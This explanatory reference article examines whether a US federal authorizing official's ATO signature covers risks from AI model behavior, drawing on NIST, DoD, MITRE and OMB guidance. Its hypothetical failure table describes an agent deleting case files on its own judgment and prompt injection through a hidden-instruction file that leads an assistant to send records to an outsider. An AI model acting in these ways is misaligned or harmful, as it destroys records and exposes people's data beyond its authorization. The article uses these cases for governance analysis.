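# Authorizing officials and the acceptance of residual risk from AI model behavior

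## What does an authorizing official sign?

An authorizing official is the senior US federal official who decides whether an information system may operate and formally accepts the risk of operating it. The official signs an authorization to operate (ATO), which a federal system needs before it goes live. Residual risk is the risk that remains after engineers have put safeguards in place and assessors have tested them. By signing, the official takes responsibility for that risk.

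Agencies developed the procedure for ordinary computer systems, where the main worry is that someone breaks in, leaks data or knocks a service offline. They now apply it to systems that contain AI models. In September 2026 the chief information officer of the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War) told the department's components to use only AI applications and services that have a formal cybersecurity authorization, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. A model's outputs and actions create risks separate from the security of the computers that host it. It can give a wrong answer when used as intended (model error). It can pursue aims or take actions that its developers and operators did not intend or authorize (misalignment). An authorized user or an attacker can also use it to cause harm (misuse). Whether an official's signature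 covers these risks depends on what the signature is in law and policy.

### The law behind the signature

The legal basis is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA). Section 3554 of title 44 of the U.S. Code makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting the agency's information and systems, including systems that contractors run for it. The protection must be proportionate to the harm that could result from "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification, or destruction". Senior officials must assess that harm for the operations under their control, decide how much security is appropriate, reduce risks cost-effectively "to an acceptable level" and test the safeguards periodically. Agencies must test at least once a year and report annually to Congress. They must also notify congressional committees of a major incident within seven days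 of having good reason to think one has occurred.

The ATO signature comes from executive policy. Congress did not create the ATO in that section, which never uses the term "authorizing official" and mentions accepting risk only in connection with supply chains. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies manage information, requires agencies to use the Risk Management Framework (RMF) in its Circular A-130. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, wrote the framework and published the current version as *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), also known as SP 800-37 Revision 2. When it announced a revision of the circular, OMB (2016) described a shift from treating security and privacy requirements as "compliance exercises" to running a continuous program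 based on risk.

The circular also defines the role, and NIST reproduces the definition in its glossary entry for *authorizing official*. Under that definition, to authorize a system means to "assume responsibility for" its operation at an acceptable level of risk. The official who signs therefore both permits the system to operate and takes responsibility for the result.

### The seven steps of the framework

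The signature comes sixth in a sequence of seven steps.

1. Prepare: the organization settles who holds which role, how much risk it will tolerate and how it will monitor its systems.
2. Categorize: the system's owner rates the system by how much damage a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do.
3. Select: the owner chooses safeguards, which NIST calls controls, and adjusts them to the system.
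4. Implement: engineers put the controls in place and record how they did it.
5. Assess: assessors check whether each control is in place correctly, operates as intended and produces the desired outcome.
6. Authorize: a senior official decides whether the risk of operating the system is acceptable.
7. Monitor: staff watch the system and its surroundings for changes and report them to the official.

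Officials authorize a particular system for a particular use. Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, a policy brief on military software approval from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, stresses that they judge people, procedures and technology together, for a specific mission. An agency that takes software from one mission to another, with different staff and procedures, currently needs a separate ATO. Carroll writes that program managers and contractors often miss this and assume that an existing approval elsewhere covers them.

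### Inside the Authorize step

NIST divides the Authorize step into five tasks, and the official's part grows from one to the next.

The first task is to assemble the authorization package. The system owner does most of this, together with whoever runs any shared controls and, where the system handles personal information, the agency's senior privacy official. The package contains the security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports, and a plan of action and milestones, which is a schedule for fixing the weaknesses the assessors found. It also has an executive summary, although NIST's guidance on that item has varied. The 2018 framework includes it, a question-and-answer guide from NIST (2021) calls it optional, and the online outline in NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), updated in September 2025, lists it without calling it optional. The summary matters because NIST expects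 staff to condense detailed findings for the official, who may therefore be deciding on someone else's selection of what was important. The official can ask for more, and when an outside company operates some of the controls, the agency has to make sure the company provides what the decision requires.

Next the official, or a designated representative, determines the risk. They read the package with the agency's senior information security officer and hear from the senior risk official, who can add information missing from any single system's paperwork, such as how much risk the agency tolerates, which other systems depend on this one, and how critical the mission is. NIST allows for further conversations with the assessors and the system owner if the official needs them to reach "a thorough understanding of risk".

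The third task is to choose whether to accept a risk or require the owner to reduce it. If the owner must reduce it, the work goes into the plan of action, and assessors retest the repaired control and add their new findings without altering the original result. If the official accepts the risk, the weakness stays on record in the assessment reports, and staff monitor it for changes in threat, vulnerability, likelihood and impact. The official also decides which risks must be reduced before the system may start.

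Then comes the decision itself. NIST lists six possible outcomes, which are three approvals and three matching denials:

- An authorization to operate, or its denial, covers a system that the agency itself runs or has run for it.
- An authorization to use, or its denial, covers a system or service that another organization has already authorized, such as a commercial cloud service.
- A common control authorization, or its denial, covers safeguards that several systems share, such as the guards and locks of a data center.

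None of the decisions on this list is a partial approval, so an official who has doubts but wants the system to run can express them only through the terms of an approval. The official records the decision and its terms and conditions, meaning the limits on operation that the owner must respect, in a decision document often called the authorization letter. The official also gives the date the authorization ends or, where continuous monitoring keeps it in force, how often to review it. The letter includes any input from the senior risk official, and a letter about common controls also specifies how sensitive a system those controls can support. The owner receives the letter with the package, acknowledges the conditions and carries them out, and the official must then verify that the owner is doing so.

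In the last task, an official below the head of the agency reports to designated colleagues on the decision and any exploitable weakness that poses a significant risk, so that they can see it alongside the agency's other risks. Each agency defines what counts as significant.

### What the official accepts, and for whom

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* has the plainest wording on acceptance, under control CA-6. The control requires an agency to assign a senior official to each system, have that official authorize the system before it starts operating, and update the authorization at intervals the agency sets. Risk acceptance appears in the explanatory discussion beneath the control, where NIST describes authorizations as decisions by which senior officials explicitly accept "the risk to organizational operations and assets, individuals, other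 organizations, and the Nation". NIST adds that officials are "both responsible and accountable for security and privacy risks" that come with the system's operation and use.

Under FIPS 200, an older federal security standard that the glossary also quotes, the official answered for risk to the agency's operations and assets and to individuals. Later definitions add risk to other organizations and the Nation. Unlike a patient who agrees to surgery, an authorizing official mostly accepts risks on behalf of people who will never see the package, such as the taxpayer whose records are in the database or the other agency whose network connects to this one.

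The official also accepts more risk than the record describes. NIST's formula covers risk to the whole country, but people can later point only to the weaknesses that assessors wrote down. NIST does not list an inventory of accepted risks among the things that the decision conveys, so a reader has to look for them in the assessment reports. This works well enough when an assessor tested and described a risk, because the report shows what the official knew. If nobody tested a risk, the official has still signed for the operation of the system, but the file doesn't show what he or she thought about that risk.

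### Who may sign

NIST requires the authorizing official to be a federal employee because authorization "is a federal responsibility". Contractors can build and run the system, write the plans and often assess the controls, but they cannot sign the authorization. FISMA helps explain this rule, because it makes agency heads answerable for information security and tells them to hold their personnel accountable for the agency's security program. A company's employee answers first to the company, under a contract. NIST also expects the official to have authority, either through control of the system's budget or through responsibility for the mission that the system serves.

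A designated representative can do almost everything the authorizing official does, including analyzing the package, talking with the system owner and drafting, but cannot approve the package or accept the risk. NIST gives accountability as the purpose of the Authorize step, and that purpose would fail if a senior official could pass the acceptance down to whoever was least able to object. NIST's guide explains that the system owner cannot be the authorizing official because the same person would then be running the system and judging it. An agency can have several officials sign together, including one from outside the agency. NIST regards this as a way to make the decision more independent, and the signers are still senior officials who accept the risk themselves.

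An authorizing official's authority comes down from the head of the agency. Under *44 USC 3506*, the head appoints a chief information officer, who reports directly to the head. FISMA has the head delegate the power to ensure compliance to that officer, who names a senior information security officer. The security officer must be professionally qualified and have security as a primary duty. Separately, senior officials are responsible for securing the systems behind their own programs. Agencies choose authorizing officials within this structure, so an official may come from the technology side or from the program that wants the system. That choice affects what the official understands and what they stand to lose by refusing to authorize the system.

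In civilian agencies, the official's discretion is also limited by OMB policy and the operational directives of the Department of Homeland Security, which agencies must follow. In June 2026 the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered civilian agencies to fix security flaws on deadlines that vary with the risk (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). An authorizing official has no general power to waive such a deadline by accepting the risk of missing it.

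The Defense Department has several chains of authority rather than one, because the Secretary of Defense and the secretary of each military department may each appoint a chief information officer. The Army and the Navy, for example, have separate chains. The department takes its definition of an authorizing official from the Committee on National Security Systems, the interagency body that sets security rules for military and intelligence systems, and that definition closely matches the civilian one. The department's workforce catalogue, in DoD Cyber Exchange's *Authorizing Official/Designated Representative* entry, lists the official and the representative as one job, even though only the official can accept risk under NIST's rules.

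NIST's standards and guidelines apply to national security systems only if the officials in charge of policy for those systems expressly approve. Under FISMA, the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, rather than OMB, hold policy authority over the most sensitive systems of their own communities. The vocabulary is still shared, because representatives of the Defense Department, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Committee on National Security Systems worked with NIST on the 2018 framework. The chain of authority exists on paper in all three settings, but in defense and intelligence the public often cannot see who may approve what. Carroll recommends that federal organizations publish the authorities they have delegated to authorizing officials, without naming the individuals, because a program manager can struggle to find the right official.

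### Residual risk in an ordinary case

Residual risk is the risk that remains after an agency has applied its controls. NIST holds that some will remain whatever response the agency chooses, and lets each organization decide how much it can tolerate.

Suppose a benefits agency runs its claims system on a server with a known software flaw. The vendor has issued a patch, but it breaks the module that calculates payments, and fixing the module will take six weeks. The deadline for fixing the flaw is eight weeks away. In the meantime, the engineers switch off the vulnerable feature, restrict the server to a small part of the internal network and set an alert for any attempt to use the flaw. NIST calls such substitutes compensating controls. The residual risk is that, during those six weeks, an attacker who already has access to that part of the network could still exploit the flaw if the alert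 fails.

The official can assess this risk using NIST's four factors. The threat is an intruder inside the network, and the vulnerability is listed in a public database. The likelihood is low, judging by recent attacks on similar servers, and the impact would be the exposure of claimants' records. If the official accepts the risk, the letter can make the six-week date a condition, and the plan of action shows who must install the patch. If the date passes without a patch, the official can withdraw the acceptance. This approach depends on past experience with such flaws and on a patch that removes the weakness once installed.

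### A yardstick for meaningful acceptance

Neither FISMA nor the framework contains a test of whether an acceptance was meaningful. Policy requires only that the right person sign after reviewing the package. This reference uses its own standard, under which acceptance is meaningful when the official has authority over the risk, has relevant information, can understand it, has real freedom to refuse, and is accountable afterwards.

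Each part has some basis in what NIST asks of officials, though NIST never combines them into a standard. Authority over the risk means that the official can change what creates it, by imposing a condition, paying for a repair or switching the system off. The power to sign is not enough. Information is relevant when it bears on the risk in question; two hundred pages on password rules don't help an official judge whether a payment module calculates correctly. Understanding is a separate requirement because an official can receive a full and accurate report and still be unable to draw a conclusion from it. NIST recognizes this by making officials under ongoing authorization accountable for "explicitly understanding and accepting" the risk.

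An official is formally free to refuse, since three of the six outcomes are denials. In practice, the official is free only if the decision hasn't already been made elsewhere and there is enough time to look for reasons to refuse. The last part, being answerable for the decision, matters because the official accepts harm that falls mainly on others. People who accept a risk to themselves already have a motive to be careful. An official's motive has to come from outside, from a superior, an inspector general, a court or Congress, any of which can later ask why the system was running.

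An acceptance can meet some of these conditions fully and others partly or not at all. The acceptance for the claims server meets them reasonably well. The official can order the server offline, has the assessors' finding and the engineers' account of the workaround, and can learn in a short conversation what the flaw allows. Refusing would delay payments for six weeks, which puts pressure on the official but still leaves a choice. If an intruder gets in during those weeks, the letter, the finding and the date are on file under the official's name.

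## Does the signature cover how an AI model behaves?

The unpatched claims server was a security problem, and the official who accepted its risk was using the framework for its original purpose. Suppose the same agency adds a language model that answers claimants' questions, and the model wrongly tells a widow that she doesn't qualify for a survivor's payment. Nobody broke in, no data leaked and the service stayed online. NIST's text supports two answers on whether the official accepted the risk of that mistake. On a narrow reading, the signature covers risks to the security and privacy of the system and its information. On a broad reading, it covers the risk of operating the system, including the model's behavior in normal use.

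### The narrow reading

The narrow reading starts from the Categorize step, where NIST has owners consider only the loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality is lost when the wrong people see information, integrity when someone improperly alters or destroys it, and availability when people can't get at it. A civilian owner can give the system a single rating, the highest of the three, while owners of national security systems rate each one separately. These ratings guide the choice of controls, and therefore what assessors test and report.

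An agency can complete this sequence without anyone looking at the model's wrong answers. A public chatbot that explains eligibility rules holds no secrets, and the agency could manage without it for a day, so its owner might well give it a low rating. That rating brings lighter controls, even though a wrong answer could cost a family a month of benefits. FISMA's wording also makes wrong answers easy to overlook, because the harms it lists all come from "unauthorized" acts, and the widow's question was an authorized use.

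The best argument for the narrow reading is the division of labor. If a programmer enters last year's payment rate into the claims system, the people who run the benefits program are responsible for the mistake. The authorizing official has security staff and security reports, but usually no special knowledge of benefits law. A signature that covered every way a system can go wrong would cover more than the official could examine, and it would mean less for the risks the official does understand.

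### The broad reading

The broad reading rests on a different part of the same document. In the Prepare step, the owner sets out the system's protection needs, which NIST says include "the security behavior of the system in its intended operational environment". A footnote gives an example of a fundamental security characteristic: the system "exhibits only specified behaviors, interactions, and outcomes". Misstating the rules for survivors is not a specified behavior. Another footnote extends assurance, meaning confidence that the system will stay trustworthy, to adversity of non-malicious origin, so no attacker is needed.

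Privacy provides further support, because NIST expects privacy controls to manage risks from authorized activities as well as unauthorized ones. An agency can harm someone by processing personal data exactly as planned, and the authorizing official still has to consider that harm. The acceptance language in control CA-6 is also broad, covering risk to individuals and the Nation from the system's operation and use.

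The best argument for the broad reading is that the official can keep the system out of service or attach conditions to its use. If the signature excludes the model's behavior, an agency may put the system into service without anyone deciding that its likely mistakes are tolerable. A claimant who loses a payment suffers the same loss whether a hacker or a model caused it.

However, the footnote supports less than it appears to, because NIST offers it as an example of what an owner might require and describes protection needs as "inherently subjective" and negotiated among stakeholders. Behavior therefore becomes part of the authorization when someone writes it into the requirements. If the owner of the claims system specifies that the model must never change a record without a clerk's approval, engineers can build a control, assessors can test it, and the official can accept or refuse the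 remaining risk. Without such a requirement, assessors have nothing to test the model's behavior against.

This approach suits actions better than answers. An agency can list the actions a model may take, such as reading a file or drafting a letter, but not the acceptable answers to every question a claimant might ask. It could require every answer to be correct, but no current language model meets that requirement every time. The most defensible reading of the framework is that an official can accept behavioral risk, and sometimes does, but the process doesn't require anyone to tell the official about it.

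### The Defense Department's guide

The second version of the *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025), issued in July 2025, adapts the RMF to systems that contain AI. DoD directly addresses the scope of the official's role in one sentence: authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance, but these metrics should inform risk decisions". In the next sentence, DoD explains that openness about how a model was developed and trained lets officials accept "the risks of using AI systems", a phrase that covers much more than cybersecurity.

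The two sentences are compatible, but together they leave it unclear who is responsible for a model's errors. Suppose tests show that an image-recognition model misidentifies one vehicle in five. The official may refuse to authorize the system for that reason, but an official who signs anyway can cite the guide to argue that someone else was responsible for the errors. DoD doesn't name that person in the guide. It leaves expectations about performance to the Responsible AI Toolkit, published by its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and to the department's individual components.

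DoD also separates the model from the system that hosts it, which the guide calls the infrastructure layer. The host needs an ATO, while the model goes through a cybersecurity assessment whose results go into the host's authorization package. Adding a model to an approved system typically does not require a new authorization, although the official makes the final decision and a change in the system's risk should lead to a new authorization decision. This approach makes sense if the risk comes from the host's weaknesses. It fits less well where the risk comes from the model's behavior, because two models can have the same security assessment results and give very different answers.

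Parts of the guide favor the broad reading. DoD lists bias, degradation and drift (a loss of accuracy as conditions move away from those in the training data) among the threats to a model in use. It calls for staff to monitor for departures from "expected, trained behavior", and it keeps the official responsible for assessing "mission risk" for as long as the authorization lasts. But in discussing security objectives, DoD treats biased output as a possible result of failing to protect data, and so as a symptom of poor security.

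The guide lets components choose how to implement its requirements within existing policy. Overall, it asks officials to consider a model's behavior and to accept the risk of using the system, but it doesn't make them accountable for how well the model performs.

### MITRE's report and NIST's unfinished overlays

MITRE, a nonprofit company that runs research centers for the federal government, took a different view in *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025). The paper matches threats to AI systems with 100 controls from NIST's catalog so that assessors know what to ask about. It leaves out fairness, equity, explainability and reliability because these "are not directly related to the security of AI-enabled systems". It proposes changes to the Prepare, Select and Assess steps but describes the Authorize step as "largely unaffected". On that view, adding AI to a system changes the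 contents of the authorization package but not the meaning of the signature.

Kressel and colleagues' table of threats is broader than their statement of scope. It describes the residual risk for each threat, and some entries concern behavior with no attacker involved. One is AI bias, which they trace to unrepresentative data and spurious correlations as well as to sabotage. They write that the remaining risk is that nobody has checked every source of input, or that the data the system receives in use have drifted from the training data. Another entry, "excessive agency", covers models with more tools, permissions or freedom to act than their work requires.

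The report reproduces a NIST list of twelve AI risks that includes confabulation, meaning confident but false output, but its threat table has no row for a model that simply makes things up. The report maps threats using ATLAS, MITRE's catalog of attacks on AI, which includes invention only when an attacker exploits it, for example by finding a name that the model tends to make up and publishing something harmful under it. A false answer given to a claimant therefore doesn't count as a security matter unless an attacker is involved.

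NIST is preparing its own guidance for AI, several planned overlays under the title *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025). An overlay adjusts NIST's standard controls for a particular kind of system. The plans include overlays for generative AI, predictive AI and agentic AI, meaning AI that takes actions with some independence, according to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) reports that the overlays will address risks to training, deployment and outputs, with a focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data.

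The work has moved slowly. NIST put out a concept paper in August 2025. In January 2026 it circulated an annotated outline of the overlay on predictive AI (NIST 2026) and asked for comments by February 13 to inform an initial public draft. The project page, updated that January, listed no overlay among its publications, so officials had no finished overlay to apply. NIST writes that organizations will be free to borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as they like. The plans don't ask an authorizing official to accept behavioral risk. They come closest where they mention outputs, but an agency can keep a model's output secret, unaltered and available even when that output is false.

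### Residual risk in the AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 does address behavior directly. Agencies and companies use it voluntarily, and it is separate from the RMF despite the similar name. It covers whether an AI system is valid, reliable, safe and fair, as well as secure. In it, NIST says that residual risk falls directly on end users and affected communities, and asks organizations to document that risk for the people who will acquire or use the system. The framework makes an organization's executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risk, but it doesn't provide for an authorizing official, a formal acceptance or a signature.

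The framework that requires a signature therefore includes little about model behavior, and a separate framework covers behavior without requiring one. DoD's *Defense AI Guide on Risk* shows how the two might be connected. Evaluators sort an AI tool's risks into six groups (social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability), give each risk a score based on its probability and consequence, choose a response, and then score it again to get the residual risk. In DoD's worked example, an extreme consequence that is likely to occur scores 12, and a response that makes it very unlikely lowers the score to 4.

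The decision maker sets the limits in advance. For example, every risk might have to score below 6 and each group's total below 30. Anyone who can't meet the limits should escalate the decision. This would give an official something definite to accept, but the scores are based on the evaluators' own estimates, and moving a risk from "likely" to "very unlikely" is a large claim to make without test results. The guide is also voluntary, and DoD states that its questions are not a substitute for an ATO.

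### Six failures, sorted

The following cases show what the signature does and does not cover. In each, the claims agency has a valid ATO and the official has written no special conditions about the model.

| Failure | What happens | Does the signature cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked document | The assistant shows one claimant another claimant's medical letter | In scope |
| Prompt injection | Hidden instructions in an uploaded file make the assistant send records to an outsider | In scope |
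| Unrequested action by an agent | The model deletes case files that it classed as duplicates | Arguable |
| Authorized user's abuse | A clerk uses the assistant to write convincing false claims | Arguable |
| Biased ranking | The model places applicants from some districts lower in the queue for no good reason | Arguable |
| Fabricated citation | The assistant supports a denial letter with a court decision that doesn't exist | Out of scope |

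The leaked letter is a loss of confidentiality even though no attacker took part. The model may have picked up the details in training or misread the request. Kressel and colleagues warn that it can be hard to find all the routes by which a complex AI system might disclose sensitive information, so an official who accepts this risk does so without a complete list of those routes.

Prompt injection is in scope because an outsider is using the system without authority. It also shows that officials already accept some risk from model behavior, because the attacker's instructions work only if the model follows them. The MITRE paper acknowledges that controls have limits, since the instructions may come from any source the agency doesn't control and nobody can fully inspect how the model will respond.

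Whether the signature covers the deletion of the files depends on the word "unauthorized". The agency gave the model's account permission to delete files, so in a technical sense it authorized the deletion, but no employee asked for it or would have approved it. If permission is what counts, the official accepted nothing more than a badly run business process. If the agency's intention counts, the model destroyed federal records without authority, which is the kind of harm that Congress described in FISMA. There is a good case that the signature covers this harm, because it is a loss of information, NIST's footnote about specified behaviors fits it closely, and familiar controls apply. Kressel and colleagues recommend limiting the model's permissions to what it needs and requiring human approval for its actions, but they acknowledge that it may be difficult to anticipate every way a model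 with the power to act could cause trouble.

If the clerk uses the assistant to copy records out of the system, that is an insider threat, which security staff have considered their responsibility for decades. Using it to write false claims involves no forbidden data. That probably breaks the agency's rules of behavior for users, so it could be called unauthorized use of the system. But the harm comes from the model's skill at writing, and account and access controls do little about that.

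The biased ranking would clearly be in scope if an attacker had tampered with the training data. Without an attacker, the argument for coverage rests on privacy, because the model is processing personal information and NIST wants officials to consider the risks of authorized processing. The entry on bias in the MITRE table also supports coverage. But Kressel and colleagues exclude fairness at the outset, and DoD relieves officials of responsibility for performance. The answer depends on the cause of the bias, which is awkward because the queue looks the same to the applicant and the official either way.

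The case for covering the fabricated citation is the weakest. Federal law defines integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and the model altered no existing information. The definition also includes authenticity, so one could still call the citation a loss of integrity. But a clerk who misremembered a case and put it in the letter would cause the same harm, and few people would call that a security failure. The signature would cover the citation only through the footnote on specified behaviors, and only if the owner had specified that every citation must be real and given assessors a way to test it.

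### The signature on an impact assessment

Civilian agencies sometimes need another signature under OMB's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025). The requirement applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, health, safety or critical infrastructure. A use still counts as high-impact if a human checks the decision. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume are high-impact unless an official documents why a particular one is not.

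M-25-21 requires someone to accept the risk of a high-impact AI model's behavior in writing. Before putting high-impact AI into use, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment that covers its purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the potential effects on privacy and civil rights, and the costs. A reviewer inside the agency who took no part in development looks for gaps. The assessment must also record "risk acceptance, supported by a signature from the individual accepting the risk", and that person must see the reviewer's comments when deciding.

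The signer doesn't have to be an authorizing official, and the memorandum doesn't give the job a title. OMB tells agencies to let trained and accountable officials accept AI risk "at the lowest appropriate level", but for an ATO, NIST reserves that decision for the senior official. An official close to the program is more likely than a senior one to understand how a wrong ranking affects an applicant, but is also more likely to want the tool and less able to stop its use.

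Agencies can lawfully avoid the signature in two ways. The Executive Office of the President lets an agency's chief AI officer waive any of the minimum practices for a particular use, after finding in writing that the practice would increase overall risk to safety or rights or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The chief AI officer can't delegate this power, and must recertify each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must publish a summary as far as the law allows. Waiving the assessment would also remove the risk acceptance, leaving the waiver as the only signed record of the decision. Small, short pilot programs are also exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.

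OMB gave agencies 365 days, a period that ended in April 2026, to document that they were following the minimum practices. An agency must now safely discontinue a high-impact use that doesn't comply. The RMF attaches no consequence this strong to a model's poor performance.

### National security systems

M-25-21 doesn't cover AI that forms part of a national security system. It also exempts the intelligence agencies from its rules on high-impact AI, even for their less sensitive systems. It still covers the Defense Department's ordinary business systems.

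The White House filled part of this gap in October 2024 with the Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security. It prohibits some uses of AI in national security systems and sets minimum practices for others that it classes as high-impact, though a chief AI officer can waive those practices. It is unclear whether the framework is still in force. In January 2025 the new administration revoked the previous president's main executive order on AI, which had called for the policy memorandum to which the framework belongs, and ordered a review of actions that agencies had taken under that order. In August 2026 the *Risk Management* page of the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office still linked to the framework as a resource for program staff. The department therefore hadn't dropped it from its guidance, but we can't conclude from the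 link that anyone must follow it.

The same page lists questions for offices that want to use AI, including who the authorizing official is. The other questions concern cybersecurity, so an office that worked through the list would identify who signs for security but not anyone who signs for the quality of the model's judgments.

### Weapons and physical hazards

Where an AI system can injure people, the Defense Department has an older way of accepting risk that covers behavior more directly. Under MIL-STD-882E, its 2012 system safety standard, engineers identify hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to death, injury, damage to equipment or harm to the environment. Hazards count equally whether they come from a software error or a broken part. Engineers rate each one by severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and by probability, then combine the two into a risk level.

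Who may accept a risk depends on its level, not on severity alone. Under the department's acquisition rules, a program manager can accept low and medium risks. A serious risk goes to the program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, and a high risk goes to the acquisition executive of the military department. The people who will use the system must formally concur before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. With an ATO, by contrast, the same official accepts both trivial and grave weaknesses unless the agency has arranged otherwise.

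Engineers can't estimate the probability of a software failure as they can for a metal part, so the standard has them rate how much control the software has over the hazard, with autonomous control at the top. This rating and the severity together determine how thorough the design and testing must be. The approach transfers well to AI models, but a fabricated citation, a biased ranking or a misleading intelligence summary doesn't injure anyone directly, so it would not normally count as a hazard and enter this process.

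Certain autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, need approval from still more senior officials. The January 2023 edition of DoD Directive 3000.09, which DoD cites in its guide, requires senior review before the department develops these weapons and again before it fields them. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve development, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

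These reviewers have to consider questions about the weapon's behavior: whether it works as commanders expect in realistic conditions, whether people can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, and what could follow from an unintended attack. Several kinds of weapon are exempt, including semi-autonomous ones that engage only targets a human operator has selected, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

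### Where two officials sign, and where nobody does

The claims agency's ranking model needs two signatures if it is a principal basis for deciding who gets benefits. The authorizing official signs the system's authorization, and an official who may be the same person signs the impact assessment. Neither signature replaces the other, because OMB applies M-25-21 to the AI function rather than to the whole system and leaves other officials' authority in place.

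The authorizing official and the program official still both have an interest in whether the model changes after deployment, and M-25-21 requires the agency to monitor the AI for security as well as performance. If an attacker gradually corrupted the data and the rankings drifted, the authorizing official might mistake it for a fairness problem and the program official might mistake it for a security problem. Under the minimum practices, the independent reviewer's comments go to the person who signs the impact assessment, but no step sends them to the authorizing official.

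An autonomous weapon can require approval from more people. If an enemy alters a vehicle's appearance so that the weapon's model mistakes it for a target, the authorizing official has accepted the cybersecurity risk, an acquisition official may have accepted the hazard, and three senior leaders have approved the weapon. This overlap is better than a missing signature because each of them had to consider some version of the mistake.

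The gaps are easier to find in ordinary office work. A drafting assistant that invents a court decision isn't high-impact if a lawyer uses it only for background, so M-25-21 doesn't require an impact assessment. The tool creates no physical hazard, and the authorizing official's package has no test for invented decisions. The agency has accepted the risk by using the tool, although no individual has accepted it.

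An intelligence agency's summarizing tool is in a similar position for different reasons. OMB's high-impact rules don't cover it, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply because the tool isn't a weapon. The 2024 framework might have required a risk assessment, but its standing is in doubt. The authorizing official accepts the risk to the network and the classified data, but no one may have formally accepted the risk that a summary sent to a policymaker leaves out the one contrary report.

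Replacing the model after everyone has signed can also leave a gap. A defense office that does this in an authorized system will usually keep its ATO if the new model passes its cybersecurity assessment. Even if the new model is more likely to act without asking for permission, the old signature stands unless the official decides that the change requires a new one.

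## What is the official told about the model, before and after signing?

An authorizing official learns how a model behaves mainly from the authorization package and, after signing, from whatever staff and vendors report. Suppose an Army logistics command wants to give its staff an AI assistant on an unclassified defense network. Its engineers choose a commercial language model that runs in a government cloud, connect it to the command's supply regulations and maintenance reports, and write standing instructions for how it should answer. Staff will ask it which rule applies to a shipment and have it summarize the reports. The first version can only read and write text, but the command hopes to let a later version order spare parts.

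The official might reasonably ask how often the assistant will misstate a rule and whether it could order something that nobody requested. The package usually contains better evidence about the assistant's permissions than about the accuracy of its answers.

### The package, document by document

The official probably reads the executive summary first. It covers the assistant's purpose, its security rating and the most serious findings. Staff may write that the assistant uses a leading commercial model with built-in safeguards. Even if that is true, the official can't tell from it how often the assistant will get a regulation wrong. Staff write the summary from the other documents, so anything missing from those will be missing from the summary too.

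The security plan is more useful. The official can learn from it that the assistant reads maintenance reports but not personnel files, and that its account can't place orders. A model with no access to the ordering system can't order the wrong part, however badly it reasons. DoD lists a baseline configuration and an inventory of components among its priority controls for AI models, so the plan should record which model the command uses. A careful system owner would also record the standing instructions, the document collection and any filter on the output, because changing any of them can change the answers. The privacy plan covers personal information in the reports and in the staff's questions. Neither plan has to include an estimate of how often the model is wrong.

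The assessment reports show whether the controls work. Thorough assessors may have hidden hostile instructions in a maintenance report to see whether the assistant obeyed them. If so, the official has evidence of how the model behaves under attack, for the version and instructions in place that week. The assessment reports normally contain no error rate for ordinary questions, because assessors test controls and few controls concern whether an answer is right. The closest control on DoD's list is information output filtering, which checks that a program's output matches the expected content. A filter can check a part number against its expected format, but an explanation of a regulation has no such format.

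If testers noticed that the assistant sometimes cites superseded regulations, someone could enter that in the plan of action and milestones. But DoD expects staff to track unmitigated cybersecurity risks in the plan until they close them. The command can remove the old regulations from the collection and retest, but this should only reduce the errors, not end them, so the entry would have no realistic closing date, which is awkward for the owner. The owner could also argue that the entry doesn't belong in the plan, because DoD's wording concerns cybersecurity risks.

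### The Defense Department's evidence about the model

DoD wants further documents about the model itself. The cybersecurity assessment that a model undergoes, instead of getting its own ATO, follows a process called Assess Only, which the department uses for technology below the level of a full system. DoD also asks for supporting evidence:

- a software bill of materials, which lists the components that make up the software
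- the source from which the department acquired the model, and the background of its training
- the results of vulnerability scans and cybersecurity tests
- records of the purchase and of later changes
- the results of testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which can include how well the model does its task

Most of this evidence concerns the model's origin and the soundness of its software. Scanners look for entries in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalog of known software flaws. The catalog can list a flaw in the software that loads a model but not a model's tendency to invent regulations, so DoD expects too much of it when it writes that identifying these entries helps give officials "a full understanding of the risks and vulnerabilities in model use". Similarly, an integrity check can show that nobody has altered the model since its release, but not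 whether the original was reliable.

The last item on the list could contain the error rate that the official wants. DoD tells teams to test whether a model performs within accepted parameters and to put the results in the package. These instructions best suit a model the department's own data scientists trained, but the logistics command bought a finished one. The command knows only what the developer publishes or agrees to disclose about the training, and it can't scan the model's files if the developer keeps them on its own servers. DoD's argument that openness about training lets officials accept the risks of AI is therefore weaker for a commercial model.

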